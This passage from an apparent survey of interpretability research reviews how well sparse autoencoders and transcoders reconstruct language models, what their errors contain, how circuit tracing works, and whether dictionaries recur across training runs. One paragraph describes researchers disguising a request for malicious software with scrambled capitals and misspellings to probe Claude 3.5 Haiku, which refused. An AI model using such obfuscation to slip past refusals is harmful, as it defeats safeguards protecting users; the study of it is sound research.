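The result for GPT-4 is similar to the invented one. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. To keep most features alive, they started each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and trained dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% were dead, which left about 15 million working features. Replacing GPT-4's activations with this dictionary's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was still only as good as that of a model trained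 with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Lucius Bushnaq, now at Goodfire, and Leo Gao have both argued that the usual way of reporting these scores makes dictionaries look better than they are. Even GPT-2 would probably recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss when measured against a zero baseline. Bushnaq also argued that most next tokens are fairly easy to predict, so a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. In 2024 he guessed that most dictionaries preserved between 1% and 10% of the original compute, or less, but he found this hard to check because many papers didn't report the numbers needed for the conversion.

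The argument about the baseline is right, but the compute figure has problems. Outsiders rarely have a good scaling curve for the model they are studying, and a figure of 10% doesn't mean the dictionary has captured 10% of the features. A dictionary that loses a lot can still be useful for a particular job. Since even a perfect score wouldn't show that anyone understands the features, Gao wanted researchers to report both the loss and whether short explanations can predict when the features fire.

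### Closing the gap since 2025

Several later projects have reduced the damage partly by changing the task. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the language model to its dictionary instead of only improving the dictionary. This is a sensible way to get a model that works with readable features, but the catalogue then describes the adapted model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

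*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) catalogues what changed when a model learned to reason at length. On text from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the base model's most likely next token differs from that of the reasoning model 39.2% of the time. Adding the sparsest set of adapter features cuts this to 13.6%, and allowing about ten active features cuts it to 9.2%. These are good results with very few features, but the catalogue omits everything the two models share.

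Shabalin and Piotrowski compared pruned neurons with transcoders, and their pruned neurons also needed a trained correction, a single linear map applied to each pruned output. Without it, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B reconstructed the layers' outputs worse than a constant average would have. Further corrections improved the reconstruction but not the model's predictions, so at least some of what a transcoder is trained to reconstruct has little effect on them.

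None of these results provides a figure for a current production model that is comparable to GPT-4's 10%. The gains are real, but they come from different tasks and are mostly in different units.

### What is in the missing part

If a reconstruction falls short only because the dictionary lacks some features, a larger dictionary should fix it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by studying the error itself, in SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites. They split it into two parts:

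$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r(x)$$

$B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the original activation $x$, and $r(x)$ is the remaining error. $B$ was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000.

The split is informative because a missing feature should make part of the error linearly predictable from the activation. If the activation contains 3 units of a direction that the dictionary lacks, the error contains those 3 units too, and a matrix that picks out that direction in the activation can predict them. A mistake that depends on which features fire together can't be predicted this simply.

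About half of the error was linearly predictable from the activation, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The error's squared length was more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variation. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens.

Shrinkage alone doesn't explain why a matrix can predict the dictionaries' errors. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and a matrix could easily predict that shortfall. But if the shortfall were all it predicted, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

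In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. For example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15 points linear and 15 nonlinear. A much larger one might leave 22%, with 7 points linear and the same 15 nonlinear. Only the linear part shrinks, so the features not yet learned would have to be in that part.

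Further experiments support treating the two parts of the error differently. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear part. The first two of these differences are small. When the team restored one part at a time while the model ran, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the restored part, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's performance.

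Gao and colleagues had seen signs of a similar floor in GPT-4. For a dictionary with $n$ features, $k$ of them active at a time, they fitted the unexplained fraction of the variance with

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Only the first term depends on $n$. With 128 active features, the formula gives about 23% unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million features and about 18% for one of unlimited size. They suggested that the floor might come from structure that sparse features can't capture, possibly including noise.

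Better encoders don't seem to remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's decoder directions but replaced its encoder with a search for the best combination of them for each activation. This cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for earlier components helped a little more, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. So researchers could trace at least some of it to elsewhere in the network.

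This suggests that the variance a catalogue leaves unexplained is a poor guide to the features it lacks. Features of this kind may never capture some of that variance, and rare features, like the court citations in the invented example, would account for very little of the rest. However, the floor is an extrapolation, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

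### Replacing every MLP layer at once

All of these tests change one layer and leave the rest of the original model unchanged. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

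$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what they write to layer $\ell$. In the full replacement model, these predictions stand in for every MLP output, while the attention layers run as usual.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
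|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same most likely next token | 50% | No figure given |

The 50% figure applies only to the research model. Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error, so a full replacement might well match Haiku less often, but the error alone is not enough to tell.

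The test was harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. The match would presumably be better on a random page, where many tokens are nearly certain. But the test was also lenient, because a replacement passed if it ranked the right token first, even with a very different probability. The match improved as the transcoder grew, and per-layer transcoders did worse.

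By this measure, a catalogue of 10 million features for a small model, with every activation exactly right, reproduces the model's choice on about half of its moderately difficult predictions. One error anywhere in the network can change the final token even if most of the computation is correct, so this result doesn't mean that the catalogue contains half the model.

### Why small errors add up

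Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder on activations from the original model. When it replaces all the MLP layers, the residual stream reaching the second layer already contains the first layer's error. The features there respond to a slightly wrong input, and some that should be just above their thresholds fall below and switch off. The residual stream leaving the second layer therefore contains the first layer's error, the resulting error in the second layer's features, and the second layer's own approximation error.

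A rough model is

$$d_{\ell+1} = g\,d_\ell + \varepsilon$$

where $d_\ell$ is how far the stream has drifted by layer $\ell$, as a share of its length, $\varepsilon$ is the new error at each layer, and $g$ is the factor by which a layer magnifies or shrinks the drift it receives. Suppose each of 17 MLP layers adds an error of 1%. If $g$ is 1 and the errors all point the same way, the stream ends up off by 17%. If they point in unrelated directions they partly cancel, and the total is about 4%. But if each layer also magnifies the drift by a tenth, errors in the same direction add up to 41%.

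Ameisen and colleagues measured something close to this by perturbing the original model and its replacement in the same way and comparing their responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They diverged further over subsequent layers, more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this test.

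*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* found the same dependence on the number of layers replaced. Divergence from the reasoning model shrank steadily as the researchers restored more of that model's own layers. This also suggests that each adapter layer approximated its own target and that later layers were not correcting the errors of earlier ones.

Errors can also accumulate across steps in image generators, which refine a picture by running the same network several times. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step. The transcoders' error on the image stream was 4–23% for one generator, FLUX.1[dev], and 1–6% for another, SD3.5-medium. However, the SD3.5-medium transcoders used 867 to 2,986 active features per token, compared with 137 to 584 for FLUX.1[dev]. They are more accurate largely because they are much less sparse, which also makes them harder to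 interpret.

### What error terms and frozen attention hide

Because the full replacement drifts from the original model, researchers trace circuits in a corrected version, which Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls a local replacement model. For a single prompt, this model adds back the exact difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.

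The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the catalogue is good, because the outputs would still match exactly if the dictionary were empty and the error terms made up the whole of the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the model's computation the features accounted for. They built an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on important nodes. The *replacement score* is stricter, because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error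 term.

If features supply 80% of the input at every step, completeness is 80% for a path of any length, but the replacement score falls from 64% for a two-step path to 41% for a four-step path. On a prompt where the next word was "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Part of that advantage comes from shorter paths. On an analogy about capitals and countries, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, whereas the cross-layer version had features only in the first layer. The cross-layer version is easier to read, and it loses nothing if the seven features really do the same thing. But Copenhagen features also excited Denmark features, which then reinforced each other, and the shorter graph didn't show this. A cross-layer feature can write the result of a later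 step directly, which uses one active feature instead of two, so training for sparsity may favour a shortcut that the original model doesn't take.

An error term has effects but no causes in the graph, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the team could not find out how the model had recognised the request. The request was unlike ordinary training text, and a dictionary is likely to do worst on such text. It is also the sort of text that safety researchers most want to understand.

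Freezing attention also hides how the model chooses where to attend. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph showed that the model had copied B from the prompt, but not why it had attended to B rather than A or C, which was the step that needed explaining. The team later found three features that fire on correct answers and affect the choice, but had to guess at the rest of the mechanism.

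The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When the model wrongly answers a question about someone it barely knows, the important fact is that the "can't answer" features are off, which a list of active features doesn't show.

### How often the method gives a satisfying account

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applied the method to Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku activated Texas features, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and switched on ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

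Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the share was hard to quantify precisely. It depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They also said that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Some of the simplification is deliberate. Standard pruning removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and keeps those responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. Researchers then group features that play similar roles, because single features are often too narrow. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. A trained reader could usually get the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. That is too slow for checking a whole catalogue, even where the graphs work.

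Failure to find a feature is also ambiguous. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned final word in about half of the poems. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. They concluded that, in safety work, failing to find something is only modest evidence that it is absent.

### Replacement models in 2026

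*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) has the highest reported match since then. Its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is not really comparable with the 50% from 2025, because the 2026 test used 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task and did not deliberately select uncertain tokens from varied text. The result shows that a replacement can be good enough for a narrow study, which is often all a circuit analysis needs.

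Changes to the transcoders themselves have brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a limit of 360 active features per token, so a layer with more to represent can use more features. Compared with a fixed limit for each layer, sharing raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts.

Neurons have become a serious alternative to transcoders. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons with their weak activations removed did much worse than either kind of transcoder. But Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores on 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units, and found that Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than neurons while transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not. Neurons also have the advantage that using all of them always gives a replacement score of 1.

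Attention is the larger gap. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) addresses it in a chess model by using sparse substitutes for the attention layers as well as transcoders for the MLPs. Every substitute explained more than 60% of the variance in its layer's output, with an average error less than 0.3 times the length of the output vector. The attention substitutes did worst in the middle layers. These scores are for one layer at a time, and errors of that size could compound considerably if all the substitutes ran together.

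Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid adding a second network by dividing up the model's own weights. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. For each input, training searches for a small set of pieces that is enough to reproduce the output. It then tries removing the others, wholly or partly, in whatever combination changes the output most. If the output still matches, the removed pieces were unnecessary for that input. An ordinary substitution test tries only one combination, removing everything outside the dictionary at once.

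The same procedure works on attention layers, where many of the pieces span several heads. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders under standard training. Its pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less. Bushnaq and colleagues also used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. VPD is the most promising of the newer approaches for a complete catalogue because it covers attention and leaves the model's own computation in place, but the model in this test is only about half the size of GPT-2 small.

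## Repeating the catalogue and testing it against controls

A dictionary that reproduces a model's activations well may be only one of many that would. One way to check is to train the dictionary again, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights. If the model has a single list of features and training finds it, the new dictionary should contain the same features in a different order.

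### Training the same dictionary twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this check on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

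Only 42% of the features passed, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for the small model. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero however many runs they added.

Many of the unshared features look like good catalogue entries. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responds to fragments of longer words, and the alignment between the two is only 0.10. Shared features still scored higher on average, and the features that fire most often were the most likely to recur.

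Agreement rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries got wider. The drop is a problem for anyone trying to complete a list, because rare concepts tend to get features only in wide dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed, so matches between layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction while most of its features are still changing. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

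Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two runs will eventually agree if both minimise the same loss, both have enough data, training reaches a minimum, and every minimum contains the same features. Paulo and Belrose's runs had identical losses and data, so either training stopped short of the best solution or there are several equally good ones.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each feature recurs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own direction. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, and they used a different model and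 a smaller dictionary, so the two results don't conflict.

The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest activations (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
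| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible type of autoencoder is also the worst at reconstruction. More training doesn't eliminate the features that almost never recur in TopK autoencoders. Their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

These unstable features contribute less to the model's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, and the loss still rose much less than when they deleted the stable ones. The unstable features respond mostly to punctuation, word fragments and similar surface patterns.

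Different runs tend to place the unmatched features in the same region of activation space but divide it up differently, so these features are not simply noise. For example, three features pointing 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point in a plane. The same three rotated by 60 degrees can too, but each feature's nearest counterpart then has a cosine of only 0.5, so none match. In a synthetic test, features confined to a shared plane recurred about a quarter of the time, while unconfined ones recurred almost always.

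This is a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement, but the real region has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of the residual stream's 768, so different runs would overlap considerably in any case. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that there may be other causes as well.

### The argument against a right size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made a more general case against a single list. It doesn't depend on random starts. In their own GPT-2 dictionaries, which used ReLU, 94% of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. Their argument concerns what happens when the size changes:

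1. A canonical list of units would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit is made of other units.
2. Small dictionaries are not complete.
3. Large dictionaries are not atomic.
4. So no dictionary size gives a canonical list.

The evidence for the second premise comes from "stitching", in which the researchers added the contribution of a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice.

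Adding a feature to the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error if its cosine similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary met this condition against a dictionary of 768, and adding them cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

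Many of the other features were narrower versions of features in the smaller dictionary, as in feature splitting. But some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggests that they are combinations, like "blue square", that reduce the number of active features without representing anything new.

To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 parts. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time when given only descriptions of the feature's parts.

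The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they may miss much of what makes the Einstein feature distinctive. The direction could also resemble those for science and Germany because Einstein is associated with both, even if the model uses "Einstein" as one unit. The meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, so there is no more reason to think that its parts are the model's own units than to think that the features it divides are.

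Someone could also reject the second premise for dictionaries much larger than any in the study, which Leask and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. This reply is weaker because, although a larger dictionary may well cover more, the pressure to list combinations grows with the number of slots.

A third reply is that the argument is correct and the problem lies in the choice of unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that splitting is unavoidable when a concept needs several dimensions and the dictionary can use only a few directions at a time. If a concept forms a continuous ring and only one feature may fire at a time, it takes 32 features to keep the error below 10% of the ring's radius and 315 to keep it below 1%. The count depends on how much error the researcher allows, so there is no single right number.

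The proposed remedy is to make each unit a small subspace described by several numbers. In Mistral-7B, the names of the months form a ring, and one such unit recovered all twelve in calendar order. The method also reduced absorption in GPT-2, though reconstruction was somewhat worse. It could make a catalogue shorter and easier to read, but the proof that it recovers the right subspace covers only an idealised case with a single feature.

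Whether a catalogue is unique also depends on how researchers scale the activations. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated data from known features and stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Undoing the stretch before training raised the average match with the true features from 0.51 to 0.91, although both versions contained the same information.

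Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Their argument makes it unlikely that simply training larger dictionaries of the usual kind will produce a finished list, but it doesn't show that no such list exists for a model.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Even a dictionary that recurs in every run might reflect the text rather than what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained dictionaries on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each dictionary.

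For the largest model, the random version's features scored about as well as the trained version's on the fuzzing test. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on a dictionary's reconstruction of them.

A random network can produce describable features because it scrambles its input without destroying it. If an input is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how strongly each underlying feature is present, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

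$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse list $z$ stays the same, but its entries now correspond to new directions. Since each token has its own embedding, a dictionary can recover features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. A real network also has nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments these preserved or even strengthened the sparse structure.

A measure of how many different tokens a feature responds to did separate the models. With $p_v$ for the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $v$, its entropy is

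$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A feature that fires on one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens scores about 3. The average score rose with depth in trained models, as later layers represented more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. The score is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, since a feature that responds to an arbitrary mixture of tokens would also score highly.

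Repeating the training also distinguishes dictionaries for trained models from those for random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries for a random GPT-2 have almost no stable features, although the descriptions can still score well. Two tests from earlier work also distinguish trained models from random ones. One checks whether the tokens a feature promotes match the text that activates it, and the other checks whether features of a chess model match facts about the board. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score is not evidence that dictionaries for trained models capture more than those for random ones, not that they capture nothing more.

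### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers left the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder directions. A third let the decoder learn but kept every direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features:

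| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 on feature descriptions, barely higher than the 0.88 for the dictionary whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. Checking whether features detect concepts is also a weak test, because among 74,000 features a few will match almost any concept by chance.

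In all 30 comparisons across two models, the fully trained dictionary explained significantly more variance than the baselines. It was also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of the comparisons and at editing facts in 20. The paper nevertheless describes the baselines as matching trained dictionaries.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot during training. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. A baseline direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still reach about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, variance explained fell to 69% and concept detection to 0.64, but editing still scored 0.68. A good score on these tests is therefore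 weak evidence that the directions in a catalogue are ones the model itself uses.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few numbers in the residual stream are far larger than all the others, especially at the first token. Early MLP layers produce these massive activations, which help attention heads attend to a token that has little to copy. They are so large that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction.

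In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how this affects the agreement between runs. They ranked features by how much deleting each one raises the loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because a dictionary can represent one dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the activation has length 10 along that direction. A single aligned feature at strength 10 would reproduce it, but so would two features at 45 degrees on opposite sides, each at strength 7.07, because their sideways parts cancel. Another run may choose a pair whose sideways parts are at right angles to the first pair's, and the cosine between the two runs' features is then only 0.5. Deleting one feature of a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which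 damages the model's predictions and makes the deleted feature look important.

A TopK autoencoder does not favour the single feature over the pair, but a penalty on strength does, because the total strength is 10 for the single feature and 14.1 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

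They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards. In the affected models, agreement on the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but agreement over the whole dictionary remained at 44–68%. Massive activations therefore explain most of the disagreement about which features look most important, but little of the disagreement about the rest. Only about 1% of live features rebuild the dominant direction, which may be why Gerasimov and colleagues, who deleted features at random, found stable features more important.

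The same dominant direction inflates reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. Among released dictionaries, excluding the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share of variance in Gemma Scope 2 but hardly changes it in Llama Scope and the original Gemma Scope.

### Making dictionaries agree

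Researchers can also try to increase agreement between runs directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. This looks like a practical way to make a better catalogue, though it requires several training runs.

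*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains each feature's encoder direction to fit its decoder direction, which improved agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook instead penalized large weights. In a small Pythia model, this raised the share of live features that strictly matched across runs from under 2% to about 35%.

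Much of that gain came from reducing the number of features. At one setting, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, so the number of matching features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, proportionally much less than the percentage that matched. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a small ordinary dictionary would do about as well, but did not test one.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the features are right. In the toy example of absorption, the solution whose general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover has the lower penalty, so a perfectly reproducible method would return the same flawed list every time.

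### Neurons and their descriptions

A catalogue of neurons avoids this problem, because the neurons are part of the model and nobody needs a second training run to find them. (Retraining the model itself is another matter, since only about 4% of GPT-2 small's neurons closely match neurons in retrained copies.)

The descriptions can still differ, depending on which language model writes them, which passages it sees, how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether the description covers the neuron's inputs or its output. Delisle and Tan had one model describe features and another use the descriptions to predict where the features fire, then swapped the two. For the same 100 features of Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.55 one way and 0.67 the other, where 0.5 is chance, so the difference came entirely from the describer and the scorer. Neurons would presumably show the same effect.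 Having two describers work independently on the same sample of neurons, with different passages, would show how much a neuron catalogue depends on who wrote it.
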